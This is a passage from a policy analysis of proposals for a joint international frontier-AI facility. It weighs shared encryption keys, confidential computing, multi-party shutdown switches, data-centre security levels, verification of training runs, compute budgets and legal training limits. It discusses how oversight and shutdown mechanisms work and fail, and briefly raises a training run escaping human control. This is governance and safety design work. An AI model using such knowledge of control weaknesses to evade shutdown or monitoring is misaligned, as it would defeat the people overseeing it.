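In practice the founders would split the encryption key and leave the encrypted model in one piece. Each share is as large as the secret being split, so nine shares of a two-terabyte model would take up 18 terabytes, whereas nine shares of a standard 256-bit key would take up 288 bytes. Members could keep backups of the encrypted model in several countries, since a thief who took one would still need six shares of the key to decrypt it. If three founders lost their shares, the other six could decrypt the model.

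The rule would treat all nine founders alike, which the United States may not accept. Six of its partners could unlock the model without it, even though it would have paid for most of the project. The founders could instead create twelve shares, give four to the United States and one to each partner, and require nine to unlock the model. The eight partners together would then be one share short, and the United States would still need five of them. This looks better for both sides than one share each, because it gives the United States a veto without reducing the partners' protection.

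The scheme protects the model only while it is stored. Computing with encrypted weights is far too slow to be practical, so once six founders have unlocked the model, whoever controls the machines that run or train it may be able to copy it.

The hardware would have to enforce the agreement as well. In "confidential computing", a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it is running. Each founder could release its share only to chips whose attestations showed they were running software the founders had approved. At a workshop on AI data centres held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), engineers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise presented work on attestation involving several parties, which is close to what a joint facility would need.

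Brundage judged these protections impractical for frontier models because a full-sized model did not fit into the protected parts of the chips. Nvidia has since advertised almost normal speeds on its Blackwell chips with the protections turned on. But they still work best against an intruder who arrives over a network, and are weaker against someone with long, undisturbed access to the machines, as a host would have after taking over the building.

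Frequent faults would make it impractical for six governments to approve every restart. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. After each one, the machines had to reload a saved copy of the model. The governments would therefore have to give the chips permission for a whole run, and would lose some control until that permission expired.

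### Shutdown switches

MacAskill wants shared kill switches as a guard against an American takeover, but they fit poorly with the rest of his plan. Forethought deliberately gives the other countries influence over only a small number of decisions and leaves daily management to the United States, whereas the power to stop the machines is a very direct form of daily control.

The plan leaves open whether one founder could stop the work alone. If any of the nine founders could, and each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 percent. Requiring all nine to agree would make a mistaken stop almost impossible, but it would also let the host block any stop by refusing to agree.

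Many intermediate rules are possible. The table also assumes that in a real emergency each founder has a 50% chance of recognising the danger and acting.

| Founders needed to stop the work | Chance of a mistaken stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Two | At most 0.3% | 98.0% |
| Five | Almost none | 50.0% |
| All nine | Almost none | 0.2% |

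Requiring two founders to agree before the work is stopped looks best on these figures. But the figures are based on the unrealistic assumption that each government decides independently. Allies share intelligence, so a single false report could alarm several of them at once, and fear of offending Washington could make them all hesitate. Even so, requiring a majority would be a poor choice, since the switches are supposed to protect a worried minority.

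The harm from a mistaken stop depends on how long it lasts. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, many separate devices must continuously signal that it is safe to go on. If any signal stops, an automatic system uses magnets to divert the beam into a block of graphite in less than a thousandth of a second. CERN tolerates false alarms because operators can refill the machine with particles within hours. A training run can also restart, from its last saved copy, and an hour's stop would set it back about as much as the faults it suffers anyway.

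If the leading cluster of 2027 costs $10.8 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues project, and lasts five years, stopping the work would waste about $6 million a day, or $180 million a month. It therefore makes sense to let one founder stop the work for a day or two, require a second founder's agreement to extend the stop to a few weeks, and put anything longer to a vote. A member that wanted to sabotage the project would then need an accomplice to do serious damage. The treaty should also limit how often a single member can stop the work alone.

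The switches would have to work in a facility cut off from outside networks. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this isolation, known as an air gap, rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the US President would have to give the order through a person on site. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, MAGIC, has the same problem because they want both isolation and the power to abort a run. Each founder could station officers at every site, but those officers would be in a weak position if the host's soldiers were there too. A better option may be the CERN principle, with chips that need regular signed permission from the founders and stop if it doesn't arrive. The permission could enter through a one-way link that carries no data out. Chips in commercial use don't work this way yet.

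MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches, and mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. No country could then stop another's machines. But if ownership followed the founders' equity, the United States would own 52 of every 67 chips, or 78 percent. If all eight partners destroyed theirs, at a loss of billions of dollars, a run that would have taken three months on the full cluster would take the United States just under four.

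### Secure chips and data centres

Brundage's plan starts with security. He observes that the largest AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones are small. His coalition would fund research on securing large data centres and then build them, perhaps as a joint venture in which companies share guards and power but keep separate chips. Governments would push chip makers to include better protections as standard, since a single customer has little bargaining power while demand for chips is so high. He would consider this stage successful once removing a model required a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

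The plan also includes regular break-in tests, possibly by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is probably as good at this as anyone, but other members would be uneasy about letting one country's intelligence agency learn the facility's weaknesses. A mixed team from several members would be less skilled but easier to trust.

Brundage's target is level 5 on a security scale devised by the American research institute RAND, at which a site could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND found that private companies may be unable to reach that level without government help, which is an argument for some kind of public project, though not necessarily an international one.

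Work on these protections has sped up, but most of it has yet to be put into practice. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that AI data centres had no security standard of their own. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compared existing standards with the threats from hostile states and insiders. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, contains a similar analysis and some basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connects the NIST draft with the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

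The July workshop at NIST included talks on proposed standards for levels 3 and 5, so even the middle of the scale was still under discussion. The level 5 proposal comes from a task force with more than 50 participants, including people from AI laboratories, chip suppliers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The proposal's first version focuses on construction, hardware purchases and other work that takes years to arrange. The task force wants this work to start now so that level 5 is still an option by 2028 or 2029. A joint facility founded in 2027 would therefore have to design its buildings for level 5 from the start, probably before its members had agreed on much else.

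RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 design for sites that run finished models. The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts and uses one-way data links. Training is harder to protect, because the chips exchange far more data and many more people need to change the software. A joint facility might therefore be able to run its models securely some time before it could train them securely.

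The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. IAPS points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, as they might an idea, and that so much data is hard to send out unnoticed. A site can make theft harder still by limiting the speed of its outgoing connection. At 10 megabits per second, sending out a two-terabyte model would take more than 18 days, but the connection could still carry about 300,000 word fragments of ordinary answers every second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had started to limit outgoing traffic for this reason. These limits don't protect the training methods, which may fit on a few pages.

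Level 5 security may also be incompatible with the way some proposals divide their sites. *Open Questions* lists unsolved problems in the level 5 standard, including whether long-distance links between secure sites can be adequately protected against the most capable states. If they can't, staff would have to carry data on physical drives, which would severely limit joint training or rule it out. If couriers carried updates between America and Europe once a day and each training step took ten seconds, the sites would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, 17 times as many as in the DiLoCo tests on small models. The two halves in MacAskill's proposal might end up training separate models, or the founders might have to accept weaker security to train a shared one.

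### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would also need to confirm that the facility was training the model it had declared, with the data and methods the members had approved. Reading all the code and logs would take too long and would reveal most of the facility's secrets to the inspectors. Brundage sees the same difficulty in arms control, where sceptical outsiders have to check a claim without weakening the security of what they are checking.

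Inspectors could use a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, in which chips regularly save a record of a model's weights during training and the developer logs the data and settings it used. An inspector picks some segments of the run at random, repeats them on trusted machines, and checks that the results match the saved records. If 1 percent of the segments were false, an inspector who repeated 300 of them would miss the deception about 5 percent of the time. In a run of 100,000 equal segments, this would take 0.3 percent of the original computing. The inspector's machines would need the weights and data for those segments, so they should stay inside the facility under joint control.

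This works only if the chips accurately record everything they do, and *Open Questions* lists the feasibility of checking workloads among the unsolved problems. Manufacturers also may not supply enough AI chips that meet the level 5 requirements in time. Simpler features are closer to use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers check where their chips are, which could help members notice if some went missing.

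Countries outside the facility would also want evidence that the project was keeping its promises. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield combines an allied training project with an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips, so that governments can be confident that nobody is developing frontier AI in ways that threaten them. The agency could inspect the joint facility as well as private developers. This would be awkward for a project led by the United States but would make the project's promises easier to believe.

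Until inspectors can verify from the chips themselves what has been run, they will depend on records kept by the engineers they are inspecting. In the meantime, members can best protect themselves by having engineers from several countries on every operating shift, with the right to report to their own governments and to halt a run.

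## Whether the facility could stay at the frontier

Shared control of a model is worth much less once better models exist outside the facility. To stay at the frontier, a joint project would have to outspend private developers, find a better method than theirs, or persuade governments to stop them.

### What the plans would spend

The Centre for Future Generations based the €30–35 billion budget for its European institution on an example costing €31.5 billion over three years: €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, €5 billion for the links between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, €1.5 billion for electricity and €1 billion for other operations. Each superchip does roughly five times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the institution would have the equivalent of about a million H100s.

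That would have been a large amount of computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of that year OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers. An institution that left inference to its members could have used nearly all of its million H100 equivalents for research and training, slightly more than OpenAI used for those purposes.

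But nobody could have built the Centre in time, and the companies kept growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the Centre budgeted for three years. If tripling its spending also triples its capacity, OpenAI will end 2026 with about five million H100 equivalents. The world's supply of chips has grown more slowly than OpenAI's computing power, but it is still far larger than the Centre's plan. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the Centre's planned total.

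The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It starts from $480 million for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, and assumes that costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they did from 2016 to 2024. The Blueprint also lists higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, and Belfield expects $1–10 billion by 2028 and $10–100 billion by 2030.

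The Blueprint's figure for 2028 is within Belfield's range, and two more years at its growth rate would give $38 billion, which is within his range for 2030. They disagree about the cost of the leading cluster, which Belfield expects to be between $100 billion and $1 trillion by 2030, while the Blueprint's growth rate gives about $74 billion.

Developers rarely publish what a run costs, so it is hard to tell which forecast for 2026 was right. Epoch AI has found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same is true in 2026, and half of the $50 billion again goes to research, OpenAI will have less than $12.5 billion for all the year's final runs, and either forecast could fit within that.

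A facility would need to budget for more than the leading training run. At $1.1 billion, that run would cost about 2 percent of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. A facility that could pay for such a run, but not for the experiments that show how to do it well, would probably waste the money.

Governments could afford to compete. Three times OpenAI's spending would be $150 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of the combined GDP of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. Getting enough chips would be harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. Three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be 30 percent of that total, and ten times would slightly exceed it.

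MacAskill's goal is easier than this, because he wants training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and a project can enlarge one run by postponing other work. But in his note for Forethought, he thinks the opportunity will not last, because he doubts that politicians would put $1 trillion into a single project, let alone $10 trillion. Governments would therefore have to start before runs become that expensive.

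Bridge powers could also afford far more than they have offered. Private partners have promised the planned European laboratory, EFAI, €800 million over five years, which is about one week of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

### How long one large run would take

The Blueprint counts 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States in October 2025 and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-managed training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, the chips in the other G7 countries would together manage about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, would take them about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year, compared with 27 days for the chips in the United States.

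A one-year training run would be a bad idea even if the six countries could link all their chips and use them for nothing else. A rival could wait six months for better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027.

However, the October 2025 counts are far too low. They come from a database of known clusters. Two months later, OpenAI alone was using more computing than the Blueprint had counted in the whole United States. The Blueprint's totals for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to 1.4 million H100 equivalents, about 8 percent of Stanford's world total.

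Customs records give a better idea of where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share is still rising, and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The Blueprint gives the EU 5 percent, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe to have about the same share in 2031. Applying these shares to Stanford's total gives a rough update:

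| Chips | H100 equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| G7 without the US, Blueprint's count | 79,000 | 1 year |
| China, Blueprint's count | 231,000 | 125 days |
| US, Blueprint's count | 1,079,000 | 27 days |
| EU, at 5% of the world total | 855,000 | 34 days |
| China, at 10% | 1,710,000 | 17 days |
| US, at 72% | 12,300,000 | 2.4 days |

The update makes a European training run look much more feasible, since five weeks is a normal length for one. But it hardly changes the gap in computing power, since the United States had 14 times as much as the rest of the G7 in the old count and has 14 times as much as the EU in the new one.

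A joint facility also could not simply take over the chips on its members' territory. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it in Europe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. It also finds that industry's share of AI supercomputing rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Governments directly control much less. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours, and EFAI's founders plan to add 100 million chip-hours a year.

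### ITER's delays and the modular reply

When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start up in 2016. By 2024 ITER had moved the start of research to 2034, and the first operation with its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, to 2039. It estimated that the latest changes would add about €5 billion to a total that was probably already above €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact figure, because each member pays its own manufacturers for the parts it supplies, and members supply most of the parts.

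Many of ITER's parts are the first of their kind, and members divided the work so that all their industries would learn from it. In 2022 ITER announced that sections of the reactor vessel did not match closely enough to weld as planned, and that some cooling pipes had cracked. Problems like these can delay the whole project, because the reactor cannot run until it is complete.

Data centres are easy to build in stages because they consist of thousands of nearly identical, mass-produced racks, and engineers can start using the first hall while builders finish the second. Belfield makes a similar point about CERN, which added larger accelerators one at a time. A joint AI project could begin with a pilot cluster and decide every year or two whether to build the next, so its members would not have to commit to the full cost at the start. During the pilot, the project would order the next generation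 of chips in advance, since companies would already have bought most of the current one.

This answers the engineering objection in the comparison with ITER well, but it doesn't address the political one. Belfield's preferred model, the F-35 fighter programme, is notorious for delays and overruns even though the United States leads it and one company, Lockheed Martin, manages it. Deciding on each cluster separately also gives a project's members a new chance to argue about money every year or two.

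Delay would also do more harm than it does at ITER, where an experiment in 2039 will still be useful. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a facility designed to match the largest training run on its planned opening date would have only a fifth of the computing it needed if it opened a year late, and a twenty-fifth if it opened two years late.

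Even if the facility opened on time, it would have to keep adding computing power to stay at the frontier. Suppose it starts with as much computing power as a rival, and the rival's then increases 2.5-fold each year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. If the facility buys nothing more, it will have 40 percent of the rival's computing power after one year and 16 percent after two. The Centre for Future Generations notes that a failed institution could still rent out its chips. That would recover some of the money, though less each year as newer chips reached the market.

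### Betting on a different method

The Centre for Future Generations would divide the institution's computing among three to ten programmes on neglected ideas. It does not want Europe to compete with American companies on their own approach, because those companies have more experience, secret methods and better infrastructure. One programme might combine neural networks with formal logic, and another might look for mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. Others could build systems that imitate human reasoning closely enough to be predictable, or study what happens inside existing models.

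The argument is that AI companies mostly copy one another, because a company that tries something very different may lose years. If their shared approach cannot produce trustworthy AI, they will all fail. A public institution can pursue approaches that will probably fail. Abecassis and colleagues add that increasing computing power may not keep improving models, and that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

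If the facility had a fifth of the leading company's computing power, it would need a method five times as efficient to match that company. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a fivefold improvement takes the whole field about 19 months. One team could achieve it alone, but would then have to keep the method secret, because a rival that learned it could use it on five times as many chips. EFAI promises open science, so it would publish the method.

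The Centre admits that models built in many different ways improve with scale, so a new method that succeeds would probably also need a very large cluster eventually. Ten programmes sharing a million H100 equivalents would have 100,000 each, about a sixth of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

The examples of cheap models are also better evidence that the facility could catch up than that it could lead. The Centre cites GPT-4o mini, which performed about as well as the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price, but OpenAI had to build the large model first. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, does about as well on several benchmarks because its developers selected and cleaned their data carefully. This is encouraging for a public laboratory, since OLMo comes from a non-profit institute. But Grok 4 already existed,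 and several benchmarks are a narrow basis for comparison.

A joint facility that stayed close behind the frontier would have some value, although free models limit that value. The Blueprint estimates that comparable open models trail the best closed ones by three months for some capabilities and by more than six months overall. If the facility trailed by a year, its members could download a better open model. They would still have a model whose training they had controlled and whose licence nobody could change, which would matter more to an army or a tax office than to most companies.

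Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership would be worthwhile even if it missed the frontier, because it would bring back researchers, collect good data and strengthen its members in negotiations. But they accept that only models able to compete at the frontier would protect members from dependence. A research programme could deliver most of the other benefits for much less than €30 billion.

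The case for pursuing different research approaches from those of companies is stronger when the aim is safety. If the facility found a way to make AI far more reliable and every company copied it, the members would lose their lead, which would disappoint governments seeking independence. But the world's most capable models would become safer, so governments worried about catastrophe would consider it a major success.

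### Giving one project the newest chips

Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would hold back rivals without imposing bans on them. It would include the United States, Britain, some European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers. As in the F-35 programme, a country's contribution would affect how much of the technology it received and when.

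The allies would have less power than under MacAskill's plan. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave but probably could not vote. The clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security. Belfield excludes China because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable, but he suggests showing it some test results and details of planned runs to reassure it.

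If the first clusters succeeded, chip makers would begin to sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. After training a model, the partnership would pass those chips on to licensed companies and move to the next generation. Private developers could join, build on the partnership's models, or train smaller ones of their own.

Belfield compares this arrangement with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. He concedes that reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power and could discourage new ideas.

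The United States may already have the legal means to keep the facility at the frontier. The Defense Production Act lets the President direct scarce supplies to national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that, read literally, it would allow a government project to take so much computing power that frontier training elsewhere became impossible. Experts disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a power to make companies fill government orders first, which would still be enough to get the newest chips.

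Companies would still have their existing chips. OpenAI could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days with the chips it was using at the end of 2025. The partnership also could not rely on Nvidia alone, because Google would still get its own chips through Broadcom. It would need priority at TSMC, which makes almost all the leading designs. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, old chips would matter less each year, and the partnership could probably pull ahead within a few years if it got most of the new supply.

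In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If they are right, making the democracies' best companies wait for chips while governments set up a partnership could waste some of that time.

### Legal limits on training

Hausenloy and colleagues would make it illegal for anyone except MAGIC to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would order cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, to block larger runs. Members would also check one another's enforcement. In the longer term they would keep a register of AI chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Training runs above a lower threshold could be allowed but require reports and audits.

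MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Members of his proposed organisation would need its approval for any run above that, and non-members would have to respect the same limit to remain in good standing.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Multiple of MAGIC's limit | Multiple of MacAskill's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Just under 10²⁵ | Almost 10 | Almost 0.01 |
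| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 0.5 |
| Largest run of mid-2026, if growth continued | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2,500 | 2.5 |

All the frontier models of 2026 and many modest ones are far above MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, so a run at the limit, a twentieth of the size, would have cost about $2 million. EFAI could reach the limit in two and a half days with its planned chip time. The limit would have stopped a handful of companies in 2023, but it would now stop ordinary university projects too. It would not affect existing models unless governments made their owners delete them.

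The leading models of 2026 have probably passed MacAskill's limit too, although no published figure confirms it. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists, used half the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and at the usual fivefold annual growth the record would have passed the limit within months. The hardware was available. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could do over 20 such runs a month, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten weeks. Lee expected the record for a single site to more than double by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a week.

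Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation, because they let developers get the same abilities with less of it. If the computation needed halves every eight months, a model as good as GPT-4 would fit under MAGIC's limit about three years after GPT-4's training. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this problem and would lower the limit over time. To keep the same abilities out of reach, they would have to halve it every eight months. After three years, the limit would be about 4.4 × 10²² operations, which 100 H100s can perform in under two weeks.

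Each reduction in the limit would give inspectors more places to watch. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that probably only about 30 organisations could assemble enough computing for a leading model in 2023. Many thousands could assemble 100 chips. MacAskill would also let his organisation adjust its limit, which starts a thousand times higher and so leaves more room for adjustment.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stricter limits, set by a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs would be monitored from 10²² FLOP and capped at 10²⁴. The agreement would also restrict dangerous AI research, including work that could make small runs more powerful. This addresses the cause of the erosion, but governments would have to police ideas as well as hardware, and ideas can cross borders without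 a customs record.

Even AI chips are hard to track. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. In a single cluster, that many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 44 days.

### A treaty with inspections instead

Some critics who share the worry about catastrophe think a "CERN for AI" is the wrong priority. They argue that without a pause elsewhere, it would just add another competitor, probably a slow one. A version that merged the leading companies and stopped everyone else might help, but it seems much harder to achieve than a treaty. They would rather have governments first agree on red lines that no developer may cross, then create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They think AI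 safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another laboratory would not provide.

Historical precedents don't show which should come first. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the treaty that bans most of them from acquiring nuclear weapons. To protect the ozone layer, governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and on binding limits in 1987.

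Belfield describes how an agency for AI might grow. National AI safety institutes would test models together, agree on common safeguards, start monitoring compliance and then try out data centre inspections. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give the agency leverage, because only countries whose rules were certified could import the most advanced chips. Governments would first give every chip an identity number, then audit a random sample. Later chips could have a built-in lock that blocked large training runs until several parties approved them.

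Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to hold. The clearest difference is that inspectors can weigh uranium and check whether some is missing, whereas a developer can copy a model and nothing will be missing. Belfield proposes counting chips instead, whose supply is easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. He finds that only one to three companies can do many of the steps in making an AI chip, compared with 6 to 59 suppliers for each sensitive nuclear item. The smuggling figures suggest that this advantage is real but smaller than the supplier counts imply.

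An agency would still be far easier to set up than a frontier facility, because it would need no share of the world's chips and no agreement on who gets the model weights. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about 4 percent of the annual spending the Centre for Future Generations proposes for its institution.

The objection that a joint facility adds a competitor applies mainly to the proposals for independence. MAGIC and MacAskill's plan both include limits on everyone else, and Belfield wants an agency as well as a joint project. Abecassis and colleagues would answer that a treaty does not give their countries an AI model, and that countries with strong AI of their own would have more say over the treaty's terms.

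The answer is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on the facility's size. With the funding announced so far, EFAI is too small to worsen a race or to free anyone from American suppliers. A facility large enough to give its members independence would also be large enough to worry the United States and China. Its founders could reduce the risk of worsening a race by promising from the start to accept any inspections and limits that those two countries accepted.

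### An exception for the facility itself

The other safety objection is to MAGIC. Governments would limit training because nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, whoever trains it. If a training run above the limit could escape human control at OpenAI, it could also escape at an international laboratory with better security. If such a run is safe enough for MAGIC, other countries will ask why they can't do one too. A complete ban is also easier to explain to the public than a ban that exempts the people who wrote it.

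*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have governments presume that anyone who broke its limits without the treaty agency's authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. The draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence at all.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC, unlike companies, would have to prove its models safe before making more capable ones. MacAskill puts more weight on the time a project would have if it had no close rival. It could slow down or pause for months at a dangerous moment, develop helpful uses before harmful ones, and protect its weights more easily. He would even accept reaching AGI sooner in exchange for the ability to pause and resume development.

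These replies work if the main danger is haste, but they are much weaker if the danger is the training method itself, because a pause helps only if researchers learn something useful during it. MacAskill's plan is more vulnerable to this objection than the other plan, since its stated aim is to build superintelligence eventually and a simple majority could approve each run.

MAGIC's requirement of proof makes it close to a complete ban for now. Unlike a ban, though, MAGIC would keep a large stock of chips and a team that knew how to use them, so it could resume development quickly after a breakthrough in safety, or after its members lost patience and dropped the requirement.
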